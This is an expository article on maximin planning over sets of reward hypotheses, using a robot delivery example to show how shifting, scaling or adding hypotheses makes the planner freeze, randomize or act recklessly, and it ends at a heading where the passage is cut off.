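# How worst-case reward planning depends on the set of reward hypotheses and on reward scaling

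## What does a worst-case planner do when it is unsure of the reward?

Worst-case reward planning is a method for choosing what an artificial agent should do when nobody is certain which reward function it should serve. A reward function scores each thing the agent might do, with higher scores for better results. A worst-case planner keeps a set of candidate reward functions, finds each plan's lowest score across the set, and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. The method comes from robust optimization, the study of decisions that must still work when some of the numbers they are based on are wrong. It matters for AI safety because people find it hard to write down, or to teach, a reward function that covers everything they care about.

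The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Moving from state s to state s′ by action a earns the reward r(s, a, s′), and the return of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

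J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary planning searches for the policy with the highest return under a single r.

When the right r is in doubt, each candidate is a reward hypothesis, and the candidates together make up the hypothesis set. The worst-case rule, maximin, solves

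max over π of min over r of J_r(π),

where r ranges over the hypothesis set. One can picture a game in which the planner names a policy and an opponent then names the hypothesis under which that policy does worst.

As a running example, a robot has to make a delivery, and the direct route crosses a surface it has never encountered. The robot can Wait, take a Detour, or take the Shortcut across the surface. Under hypothesis A, crossing the surface is harmless. Under hypothesis B, the surface is fragile, and the user would much rather keep it intact than get a quick delivery. The robot moves the same way under both hypotheses, so they differ only in the reward.

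| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −20 |

Maximin picks the Detour, with a worst return of 4.

### Why plan for the worst reward

Worst-case planning makes most sense when an agent has learned its reward from people and then meets a situation that its training did not cover. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions explain that behaviour equally well in the expert's environment, but they can have different best policies in a new one, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one function over another.

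This ambiguity can be very large. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) consider rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. They assume that the training data reflect only the long-run values of actions in the training environment, which holds for most standard kinds of demonstration. They prove that if the transition probabilities then change for some states and actions, a learned reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still give any expected reward for exactly those states and actions. In the simplest case, a robot has only ever driven over tiles that do not break, so its experience gives no information about the reward for breaking one.

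Maximin is a rule for when the robot can't stop and ask the user about the surface. In the example, taking the Detour gives up 6 if the surface is harmless and avoids a loss of 24 if it is fragile, which looks like a sensible trade without further information. Inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written reward only as evidence of the intended one, has used worst-case planning for this purpose. More recently, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) used it in an algorithm that estimates how often the current policy visits each state, constructs the worst-case reward for those visits, updates the policy against that reward, and repeats.

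Lazzati and Metelli think worst-case methods can be too conservative, and they prefer to average. The worst-case method they discuss is minimax regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines it by a policy's largest shortfall from the best policy for each candidate problem, so it is a different rule from maximin over returns.

### What averaging leaves out

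An averaging planner gives each hypothesis a probability and maximizes the expected return. Let q be the probability of B. The Shortcut is then worth 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q, which beats the Detour's 4 when q is below 0.2. Maximin picks the Detour however small q is, because its rule doesn't use q.

Averaging seems to take the uncertainty into account, but it amounts to planning for one reward function. The reason is in Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on planning with uncertain parameters. Once the transition probabilities are known, a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on each step is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes it, and these weights do not depend on r. So if hypothesis rᵢ has probability pᵢ, then

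p₁J_r₁(π) + p₂J_r₂(π) + … = J_r̄(π), where r̄ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

and the best policy on average is simply the best policy for the average reward r̄. Lazzati and Metelli rely on the same fact when they plan with the centroid, or centre of mass, of a set of rewards.

This calculation doesn't reflect how much the hypotheses disagree. At q = 0.1 the Shortcut is worth 7, the same as if both hypotheses gave it 7. This isn't obviously a mistake. The −20 is already supposed to measure how bad the damage would be, so a planner who trusts q has fully accounted for the damage, and extra caution needs a further argument. The best argument available is that q is untrustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation the probability of B may be little more than a guess, and the decision depends on whether that guess is above or below 0.2.

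The maximin robot acts like an expected-return maximizer who puts the probability of B above one in five, whatever the evidence for B. To see why, suppose the opponent picks q, the probability of B, instead of a hypothesis, and the planner then maximizes expected return. The planner gets the larger of 4 and 10 − 30q. This is lowest when q is 0.2 or more, where it equals 4, the same as the maximin value. Grand-Clément proves the general form of this equality for closed and bounded sets of rewards that contain every average of their members.

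### Randomized policies

The robot could also toss a coin to choose between two plans. This never helps a planner that maximizes expected return, because the value of the toss lies between the values of the two plans. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard objective always has a best policy that uses no randomness, and that training on a spread of reward functions often collapses to average, unspecialized behaviour.

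Under maximin, a mixture of policies can have a higher worst-case return than any policy in it. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions. Reward r₁ gives 1 per step for the first action and 0 for the second, and r₂ does the reverse. Always taking the same action has a worst-case return of 0. Taking the first action with probability x has a worst-case return of min(x, 1 − x)/(1 − γ), which is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 5 if γ = 0.9.

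The general reason takes one line. If a policy follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise, then

min over r of [pJ_r(π₁) + (1 − p)J_r(π₂)] ≥ p · min over r of J_r(π₁) + (1 − p) · min over r of J_r(π₂),

because on the left a single hypothesis has to serve for both policies, while on the right each policy meets its own worst one. The inequality is strict only when no hypothesis is worst for both. In the running example B is worst for the Shortcut and tied for worst for the Detour, so mixing gains nothing: a robot that takes the Shortcut with probability p and the Detour otherwise has a worst return of 4 − 24p. The Detour remains the maximin choice with randomized policies allowed.

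For a finite hypothesis set, finding the best mixture is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The planner represents the policy by how often each step occurs, then maximizes a number t subject to t ≤ J_r(π) for every hypothesis r.

The guarantee from mixing holds only on average over the coin. If r₂ is correct and the coin selects the first action, the agent earns nothing on that step. Grand-Clément also objects on practical grounds that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which a hospital might have trouble explaining to its doctors. Other objectives lead to the same coin for other reasons. GX-Chen and colleagues draw several actions from the policy, score the best of them under each reward function, and average those scores. With r₁ and r₂ equally likely, their unique best policy is again half and half, but it mixes out of optimism about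 the best of several tries, whereas maximin mixes to hedge a single try.

The best action in a state can also depend on where the agent might have started, which never has to happen with a single known reward. In a one-step example from Grand-Clément, the rewards depend on an unknown t between 0 and 1. In the first state, one action earns 1 − t and the other −1. In the second state, one action earns 0 and the other 2t − 1. An agent sure to start in the second state should take the safe 0. If both starts are equally likely, it should randomize evenly in the second state, because the risky action there earns more when t is high, which is when the best action in the first state earns less.

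All of this assumes that the agent never sees the rewards it earns. In the two-action example, an agent that saw them could try one action, learn which reward applies, and earn 1 on every later step. Its worst return would be 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5 at γ = 0.9, compared with 5 for the fixed coin. This advantage disappears if the hypothesis set also contains the averages of r₁ and r₂. One of these pays 1/2 for either action, so the worst return cannot exceed 5 whatever the agent does or learns. Not seeing the reward is the realistic assumption for a robot that is unsure whether a user cares about a surface, because the robot can see the surface crack but not how much the crack matters to the user.

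### What evidence cannot settle about a reward

Evidence about people's wishes rarely determines exact returns like those in the robot's table. Even unlimited data would be consistent with several reward functions, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. Some of the remaining ambiguity changes which policy is best, as with the tiles, but ordinary planning can ignore the rest. Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis (a shift) or multiplying every return by a positive factor (a scale) does not change the ranking of policies under that hypothesis.

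Shifts can enter a reward function in disguise. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each of the terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows. So from a fixed start state, shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), even though it may change the reward at every step. Skalse (2025) proves this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and also proves a converse, that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, including randomized ones,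 exactly when the returns under one are a shifted and scaled copy of the returns under the other.

How much of the shift and scale the data can settle depends on the kind of data. These are the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data, a fixed environment and a fixed start state:

| Evidence | Shift | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of an expert who errs at a known noise level | open | settled |
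| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, noise level known | open | settled |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | open | open |
| Preferences between gambles over trajectories | open | open |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, noise level known | settled | settled |

Noisy data determine more about the reward than clean data because these models assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes carries information about the size of the difference. An expert who never errs shows which policies are best but leaves much of the ranking of the others open, so their choices reveal less than those of an expert who errs at a known noise level. The noise level must be known because doubling every reward while halving the parameter for the expert's precision produces identical data, and for real people that parameter is a guess.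 The last row is an exception on the shift because it allows comparisons between a single step and an empty trajectory, which has a return of zero by definition.

So even if a person whose wishes fit hypothesis B answered every question about whole trajectories without error, including questions about gambles, the returns for Wait, Detour and Shortcut could still be 0, 4 and −20, or 5, 9 and −15, or 0, 2 and −10.

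## Why do the zero point and the scale of each reward hypothesis matter?

A planner that used only hypothesis B would rank the three plans the same way under any of these sets of numbers. A worst-case planner compares B's returns with A's, so the choice of numbers can change its plan. Suppose A still gives 0, 4 and 10. If B gives 0, 4 and −20, the robot takes the Detour. If B gives 5, 9 and −15, a robot that can randomize takes the Shortcut one time in six.

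### Changing every hypothesis together

Nothing happens if the same change applies to every hypothesis. Write Jᵢ(π) for the return of policy π under hypothesis i. Multiplying every return by the same positive b and adding the same c gives

min over i of [bJᵢ(π) + c] = b · min over i of Jᵢ(π) + c,

so the policy with the highest worst return before the change still has it afterwards. It doesn't matter whether a designer counts in dollars or in cents, as long as every hypothesis uses the same unit.

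Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove this as a lemma. They show that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, solves a maximin problem over a particular set of reward functions. The lemma implies that many other sets have the same solution.

Their proof adds c to the reward at each step and assumes that every episode lasts T steps, so every return changes by cT. If episodes never end and the discount factor is γ, every return changes by c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can end an episode early, the change in return depends on the episode's length. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work by Martin and colleagues. All rewards are negative except in a shutdown state that the agent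 cannot leave, where the reward is zero, so the best policy is to shut down as soon as possible. Adding a constant large enough to make all the other rewards positive would reverse that preference, even with a single hypothesis.

### Shifting one hypothesis

Now subtract 100 from every return under A and leave B alone.

| Policy | Return under A, less 100 | Return under B | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
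| Wait | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Detour | −96 | 4 | −96 |
| Shortcut | −90 | −20 | −90 |

The robot takes the Shortcut. The Shortcut is still better than the Detour by 6 under A and worse by 24 under B. But A's returns are now so low that A is the worst case for every plan, so the robot maximizes A's return as though B were not in the set. Lowering A's returns has made the robot less cautious because A is the hypothesis under which the surface is harmless.

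A designer can accidentally cause such a shift through potential-based shaping. Shaping the reward for A with a potential that equals 100 in the start state, perhaps to speed up learning, gives the values in the table above.

Smaller shifts have smaller effects if the robot can randomize. Suppose we subtract k from A, and the robot takes the Shortcut with probability p and the Detour otherwise. Its expected return is 4 + 6p − k under A and 4 − 24p under B. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = k/30. At k = 15 the robot takes each route half the time, and from k = 30 onwards it always takes the Shortcut. Raising B by 5 has the same effect as lowering A by 5, because the two changes differ only by a shift common to both hypotheses. Either change gives p = 5/30, which is the one time in six from the start of this section.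 Lowering B doesn't change the robot's plan in this example, because the Detour is also the best plan for B alone.

A hypothesis therefore has more influence the lower its returns are. Eysenbach and Levine observe that if a designer takes any reward function in the set, adds a positive constant to a copy of it, and includes that copy in the set, the solution stays the same, because the original is always lower than the copy. Replacing the original with the copy, however, can change the solution. If the designer replaces B with B plus 100, the robot again takes the Shortcut.

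Distributionally robust optimization, a counterpart in machine learning, trains a model to minimize the highest of its average errors on several groups of data. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, consider a group whose examples come from bad cameras, for example. The error on that group is systematically higher than on the others, so the method amounts to training for that group alone, and it will improve accuracy there slightly even at a massive loss of accuracy elsewhere. They propose subtracting a calibration constant from each group's error before comparing the groups. In their view, choosing these constants amounts to describing which outcome would be acceptable, which the optimization cannot determine.

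### Which policies can shifts select?

Nearly every policy that anyone would consider is a maximin policy for some choice of shifts. This holds for any policy π* that is weakly Pareto-efficient (weakly efficient for short), meaning that no other policy has a higher return under every hypothesis at once.

To prove this, we subtract Jᵢ(π*) from every return under each hypothesis i. The return of π* is now zero under every hypothesis, so its worst return is zero. Since π* is weakly efficient, any other policy π does no better than π* under at least one hypothesis, so its shifted return there is zero or less. The worst return of π is therefore at most zero, and π cannot beat π* in the worst case.

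The converse also holds for a finite hypothesis set. If some policy is better than π* under every hypothesis, it remains so after any shifts, so its worst return is higher. Some choice of shifts therefore makes a policy worst-case optimal exactly when the policy is weakly efficient, although it may tie with others. In the running example, the weakly efficient policies are the Detour, the Shortcut and every mixture of the two. No shift can make the robot Wait, because the Detour is better under both hypotheses. Ruling out policies like Wait is a very weak guarantee, and averaging over the hypotheses also provides it, whatever probabilities the planner uses.

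The shifts influence which policy maximin chooses, much as the probabilities do in averaging. When the planner can randomize and the hypothesis set is finite, a policy is weakly efficient exactly when it maximizes some weighted average of the returns. The original maximin robot behaves as if q, the probability of B, were above 0.2, and the robot with A lowered by 100 behaves as if q were zero. A planner who chose maximin out of distrust for q should be just as worried about how the shifts were chosen.

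Słowik and Bottou prove a related result for trained models, which can't be mixed as conveniently as policies can. Suppose a model is a local minimum of the average error on some mix of the groups, so no small change to the model lowers that average. Then it is also a local minimum of the worst-group problem if, as in the proof above, we subtract a calibration constant from each group's error, with the constant equal to that group's error under the model. This holds because a nearby model with a lower calibrated error on every group would also have a lower average error on the mix.

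### When people choose the shifts on purpose

Multi-objective optimization, which studies choices with several conflicting goals, has deliberately used this freedom for decades. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, describes a method in which the user sets a target for each objective. In its simplest form, the method subtracts these targets from the outcomes and maximizes the smallest difference. If the targets are out of reach, it misses each by about the same amount. If they are within easy reach, it exceeds them all. If they match an efficient outcome, it returns that outcome, even when the options are discrete and can't be mixed.

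If the largest attainable value is negative, no option reaches all the levels. If it is zero, some option reaches them all, but none exceeds them all. If it is positive, some option exceeds them all. When the levels are the returns from doing nothing, the sign of this value indicates whether the agent has any reason to act.

Wierzbicki also warns that plain maximin can return an outcome that another option matches on one objective and beats on another. The reckless robot could make this mistake if there were a gentler way across the surface that also returned 10 under A, but −5 instead of −20 under B. With A lowered by 100, both crossings have a worst return of −90, so maximin ranks them equally. Wierzbicki's remedy is to add a small multiple of the sum of the differences to the smallest difference, which breaks such ties in favor of the better option. This hardly affects the main problem,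 because a small enough bonus for B's return won't make the robot choose the Detour again.

Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, accepts that the method's answer depends on the scaling of each objective as well as on the reference levels, but regards this as a technical matter. The method is safe for its intended users because the program proposes an outcome, and the decision maker either accepts it or asks for different levels. A robot that cannot ask has no such check, so the user gets the first outcome it computes, even though the shifts in its reward hypotheses may come from shaping or from whatever constant a learning algorithm happened to settle on.

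### Scaling one hypothesis

One way to determine the shifts is to pick a reference point and set its return to zero under every hypothesis. The running example does this with Wait. The scales can still vary, because multiplying a hypothesis by a positive number keeps that return at zero.

Suppose the designer multiplies B by 10, so that Wait, Detour and Shortcut return 0, 40 and −200. Breaking the surface now looks ten times as bad compared with anything under A, and one would expect the robot to be at least as careful as before. If it can only choose one of the three plans, it still takes the Detour, with a worst return of 4. If it can randomize, it takes the Shortcut with probability p and the Detour otherwise, and its returns are

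4 + 6p under A and 40 − 240p under B.

These are equal, at about 4.9, when p = 36/246, or about 15%. So scaling up the rewards under the hypothesis that calls for caution has made the robot less cautious. Its return under B, measured on B's original scale, has fallen from 4 to about 0.5.

This happens because the Detour is better than Wait under B, and multiplying B by 10 increases both that benefit and the damage. At the Detour, B's return is 40 and A's is 4, so A is the worst case. The robot can raise its worst-case return by giving up some return under B to gain a little under A, and it keeps doing so until the two returns are equal. In general, scaling up a hypothesis makes it less likely to be the worst case where its return is positive and more likely where its return is negative.

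With a factor of s ≥ 1 instead of 10, the same calculation gives p = (4s − 4)/(24s + 6), which rises towards 1/6 as s grows but never reaches it. On any scale, the robot's return under B is zero at p = 1/6 and negative above it. When s is very large, the robot therefore comes close to maximizing its return under A subject to the constraint that its return under B is no lower than that of Wait. When s is below 1, the robot stays on the Detour.

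Rescaling can change the robot's choice even when the robot doesn't randomize. A fourth plan, crossing very slowly, might return 7 under A and 1 under B. On the original scales its worst return is 1, so the robot prefers the Detour. Multiplying B by 10 raises the slow crossing's worst return to 7, above the Detour's 4, so the robot crosses the surface.

An averaging planner reacts to the tenfold B in the opposite way. The Shortcut now gains 6 if A is true and loses 240 if B is true, so the planner takes it only when the probability of B is below 6/246, or about 2.4%, instead of 20%. Averaging depends only on the differences between plans under each hypothesis, and B's differences have grown tenfold. Maximin also depends on how high B's returns are compared with A's. Averaging therefore still needs someone to set the scale of each hypothesis, but adding a constant to every return under one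 hypothesis has no effect on it. John Milnor listed this invariance among his axioms for choice under ignorance.

### Which policies can scales select?

Suppose the reference has zero return under every hypothesis, and let π* be a weakly efficient policy whose return Jᵢ(π*) is positive under every hypothesis i. Then some choice of scales makes π* a maximin policy.

The proof is like the one for shifts, with division in place of subtraction. We divide every return under each hypothesis i by Jᵢ(π*), so the return of π* becomes 1 under every hypothesis. If another policy had a worst return above 1, it would have a higher return than π* under every hypothesis, and π* would not be weakly efficient.

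If at least one policy beats the reference under every hypothesis, the maximin policy does too, whatever positive scales are chosen. The first policy's worst return is positive at any such scales, and the maximin policy's worst return is at least as high. In the running example, the scales can produce any probability of the Shortcut from zero up to, but not including, 1/6. Fixing Wait at zero is therefore useful because it rules out a robot that always takes the Shortcut, but it doesn't settle how much of the benefit under B the robot may give up for a gain under A.

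If no policy beats the reference under every hypothesis, the reference is a maximin policy at every choice of positive scales. Every policy then has at least one hypothesis under which its return is zero or less, and multiplying by a positive number cannot make that return positive. Every policy's worst return is therefore at most zero, and the reference's is exactly zero. If the Detour is blocked, for example, taking the Shortcut with any probability p > 0 returns −20p under B, so the robot freezes, choosing to Wait however the designer scales A and B.

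The selection result for scales closely resembles results for weighted Chebyshev scalarization, a common method in multi-objective optimization that minimizes the largest of several weighted costs. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) states that varying the weights can reach every weakly efficient solution that is strictly comparable with the reference point, meaning either better than it on every objective or worse than it on every objective. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) states that a solution is weakly efficient if and only if it solves the weighted problem for some positive weights. This version doesn't need the comparability restriction because the method adds a constant to any cost that might be negative, which makes zero, the reference point, better than any attainable cost. For the robot, zero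 is the return of Wait. Some plans do better than Wait under one hypothesis and worse under another, and no choice of scales will select those plans.

In that field, being able to reach every efficient solution is an advantage, because an engineer may want to see every reasonable compromise before choosing one. Weighted sums often cannot reach them all. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) describes a case where the efficient outcomes form a straight line. A weighted sum selects the points between the line's endpoints only at one exceptional weight, where it selects all of them at once, whereas the Chebyshev method can characterize all the weakly efficient outcomes even when they form an irregular shape. The robot's mixtures of Detour and Shortcut form such a line, with the exceptional weight at q = 0.2. Because the robot has to act on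 a single answer, the flexibility of the Chebyshev method means that arbitrary weights determine what it does.

A planner who doesn't know the right scales might try to be robust to them as well, by putting every positive multiple of A and B into the hypothesis set. Eysenbach and Levine caution that a policy that is maximin for each rescaled set separately need not be robust to all of them combined. In the running example, small enough multiples bring the Detour's return arbitrarily close to zero, so its guaranteed return under the combined set is zero, the same as Wait's. Any policy with a negative return under A or B has no lower limit on its return. The maximin rule still excludes those policies, but it gives the robot no reason to make the delivery. Including every shift is worse, because then no policy's return has a lower limit and the rule ranks all policies equally.

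## When does one extra reward hypothesis change the plan or stop the agent from acting?

Putting every rescaled copy of A and B into the set takes away the robot's reason to make the delivery, but a single extra hypothesis can do the same. Whatever the new hypothesis is, it cannot raise any policy's worst return. Over the enlarged set, the worst return of π is

min(old worst return of π, J_new(π)),

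which is at most the old one. So the best guarantee available to the robot falls or stays where it was.

Adding a hypothesis to the set can make the robot bolder if the new hypothesis gives Wait a much lower return. Economists have a result in the other direction for a version of maximin in which the set contains probability distributions over events instead of reward functions. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) recounts that Ghirardato and colleagues showed that a decision maker becomes less averse to ambiguity as the set shrinks. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) defines one agent as more ambiguity-averse than another if it prefers a constant option, one with the same outcome in every event, whenever the other agent does. For the robot, Wait is a constant option only while it returns the same amount under every hypothesis, so the economists' result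 doesn't cover a new hypothesis that lowers Wait's return.

### Hypotheses that change nothing

Adding a duplicate of an existing hypothesis, or an average of existing ones, has no effect. For example, the equal average of A and B gives Wait, Detour and Shortcut returns of 0, 4 and −5. A weighted average of several returns is never below the lowest of them, so adding an average hypothesis doesn't lower any policy's worst return. This assumes, as before, that the robot doesn't see the rewards it earns. A new hypothesis also has no effect if some average of the existing ones gives every policy an equal or lower return.

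A new hypothesis can also lower some worst returns without changing the plan. If it gives the current plan at least its old worst return, that plan's worst return stays the same, and no other plan's can rise. A hypothesis of 0, 4 and −1000 would therefore leave the robot on the Detour. The plan can change only if the new hypothesis gives the Detour less than 4, and even then it may not. With a new hypothesis of 0, 3 and 2, the Detour is still the best choice, though its worst return falls from 4 to 3.

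### A mild hypothesis that stops the robot

Let hypothesis C be that all movement is slightly harmful, perhaps because the user dislikes the noise.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Return under C | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −1 | −20 |

The robot now Waits. Randomizing doesn't help, because a policy that moves with probability m returns −m under C.

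The maximin robot's choice doesn't depend on C's probability. An averaging planner that gives C a probability of c values the Detour at 4(1 − c) − c = 4 − 5c, so it prefers the Detour to waiting whenever c is below 80%. If c is one in a million, the maximin robot gives up almost 4 on average to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1. The size of the harm doesn't matter either, since returns of 0, −0.01 and −0.01 under C would have the same effect. A designer could drop C as too improbable, but would then need a rule for which hypotheses to drop.

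Whether the robot freezes depends on C's zero point. If we add 5 to every return under C, the returns become 5, 4 and 4, and the robot takes the Detour again. When Wait returns zero under every hypothesis, adding another hypothesis can lower the worst-case returns of the other policies but not that of Wait, so once the robot has frozen, adding more such hypotheses cannot make it move again.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the same behaviour with two actions. If one action has a value of zero under every hypothesis, the agent picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. The paper calls this clearly undesirable because the zero is typically arbitrary. It then considers setting the initial state to zero on purpose, and lists as an advantage that the agent will try to stay in place when its reward estimates vary widely. The two judgements are compatible if staying in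 place is safe.

Financial economics has a counterpart, portfolio inertia, in which an investor who plans for the worst of several probability distributions neither buys nor sells over a range of prices. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) credits the result to Dow and da Costa Werlang and notes that it relies on the investor having no other risky holdings. If the investor already carries a risk that no trade can remove, staying out of the market doesn't provide a certain outcome.

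### A disaster that makes the robot reckless

The robot is in a similar position if waiting might itself be terrible. Suppose that under hypothesis D the package contains urgently needed medicine.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Return under D | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | −90 | −90 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −50 | −50 |

The robot takes the Shortcut. Every return under D is lower than every return under A or B, so the robot maximizes only D's return, just as it maximized only A's when A was lowered by 100. It will cross the surface even if B is almost certainly true.

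When D's returns are measured relative to Wait, they become 0 for Wait, 10 for the Detour and 50 for the Shortcut, and the robot keeps to the Detour. D no longer affects any policy's worst return, because its returns are never below A's. This prevents the reckless choice, but it also makes the robot ignore the urgency D represents. The Detour still returns 40 less than the Shortcut under D, and the robot disregards that loss however probable D is. A planner that averages over the hypotheses and gives A and B equal probability would switch to the Shortcut once D's probability passed 9/49, or about 18%, with or without the shift in D's returns.

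If the designer divides D's returns by 10, to 0, 1 and 5, D affects the plan somewhat again, and the robot hurries more even though the disaster is a tenth as bad. The Detour is then worth only 1 under D, so a robot that can randomize takes the Shortcut with probability 3/28, or about 11%, which raises its guarantee to about 1.4.

### An exact test for freezing

With three plans it is easy to see from a table whether the robot will freeze. For larger problems there is a general test. Let π₀ be the reference policy, and write the gain of π under hypothesis i as

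Gᵢ(π) = Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π₀).

If the hypothesis set is finite and the agent can randomize, the reference policy is a maximin policy for these gains if and only if it is optimal for some weighted average of the hypotheses.

One half of the proof assumes that the reference policy is best for some average of the reward hypotheses. Every other policy then has an average gain over the reference of zero or less. At least one of the gains in that average is therefore zero or less, so the policy's worst gain cannot be positive.

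For the converse we need the minimax theorem, which gives

max over π of min over w of Σ wᵢGᵢ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢGᵢ(π),

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. The lowest weighted average of a policy's gains puts all the weight on its lowest gain, so the left side is the best worst-case gain. If the reference is a maximin policy, this equals zero. The right side is then zero too, so there are weights at which no policy has a positive average gain, and the reference is best for that average. The theorem applies because the average gain is linear in the weights and in the returns, and because the combinations of returns that policies can achieve form a convex set. Grand-Clément proves the latter for known transition probabilities: the achievable combinations are exactly the averages of those achieved by policies without randomness.

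Shifting or rescaling the returns under a hypothesis doesn't change the test's result. Subtracting Jᵢ(π₀) from every return under hypothesis i lowers every policy's average by the same amount, so the designer can run the test on the original rewards. Rescaling a hypothesis only changes the weights needed. The designer can compute the best worst-case gain with the same linear program as before, after subtracting the constant Jᵢ(π₀) from the returns under each hypothesis i.

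In the example with C, Wait is best on average only if the weight on C is at least 80%. The frozen robot therefore acts like an averaging planner who is at least 80% sure that movement is harmful, even though the weights in the test are not probabilities supported by evidence. A milder C requires a more extreme belief to justify waiting. If the harm were 0.01 instead of 1, the required weight would be over 99.7%. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) draws the same link between maximin and a worst-case prior for agents unsure which decision process they face.

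In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022), a trader who plans for the worst abstains at prices between −1 and 1 if their set of beliefs is rich enough. An ordinary trader with a single belief would also abstain if, at each of those prices, they expected the asset to be worth exactly its price. So we can't tell which kind of trader someone is just from seeing them abstain.

### Freezes that no single hypothesis causes

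The simplest way to fail the test is to include a hypothesis under which the reference is the best policy, as C does, since all the weight can go on it. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of this for agents that learn from a fixed set of data. Its algorithm, ARMOR, looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference, across all the models of the environment that fit the data. If the reference is optimal for any of those models, ARMOR cannot improve on it. In experiments with a reference copied from expert behaviour, ARMOR's policy was clearly better than the reference on 5 of 14 datasets and no worse on the other 9, judging by overlapping confidence intervals. According to the paper, a near-expert reference can be hard to improve on.

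But the agent can also freeze when some action is better than doing nothing under every hypothesis. Let E be the hypothesis that the Detour disturbs someone (a return of −6) and the Shortcut is mildly useful (a return of 2), while doing nothing has a return of 0.

| Policy | Return under B | Return under E | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Shortcut | −20 | 2 | −9 |

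Under B alone the robot would take the Detour, and under E alone it would take the Shortcut. With both in the set it waits, because waiting is the best plan under their equal average. Waiting is also best under any average that gives B a weight between 1/11 and 3/5. No plan can gain under both hypotheses, because gaining under B requires taking the Detour more than five times as often as the Shortcut, and gaining under E requires taking the Shortcut more than three times as often as the Detour.

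E would not stop a robot whose only other hypothesis was A, because the Shortcut is better than waiting under both. Whether E causes a problem depends on the other hypotheses in the set, so a designer who checks separately that each hypothesis gives the robot a reason to act will miss it.

Checking the plans one at a time can mislead in the opposite direction. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies an agent that knows its reward but not the transition probabilities, and maximizes its worst-case gain over a baseline policy. In the paper's example, one option gains 1 under one model and 0 under the other, and a second option does the reverse. As in the earlier two-action example, choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. The freeze test gives the same result, because with weights w and 1 − w on the models,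 one of the options always has an average gain of at least 1/2, so the baseline is never best for any weights. An agent that cannot randomize would still have no guaranteed gain.

Petrik and colleagues also criticize a stricter rule, which accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best return. This rule compares the two policies under different models, so a baseline can fail when compared with itself. In the example with D before the shift, Wait's worst return is −100 and its best is 0, so the rule would reject Wait even when Wait is the baseline.

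The reference may also only tie for best. Suppose we add to A and B a hypothesis under which the user is indifferent, so every plan returns 0. The Detour's worst return then drops to zero, the same as Wait's. The Detour is better than Wait under two hypotheses and no worse under the third, but plain maximin gives the robot no reason to choose it. Wierzbicki's small bonus for the sum of the gains would break the tie in favour of the Detour.

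### A reward and its opposite

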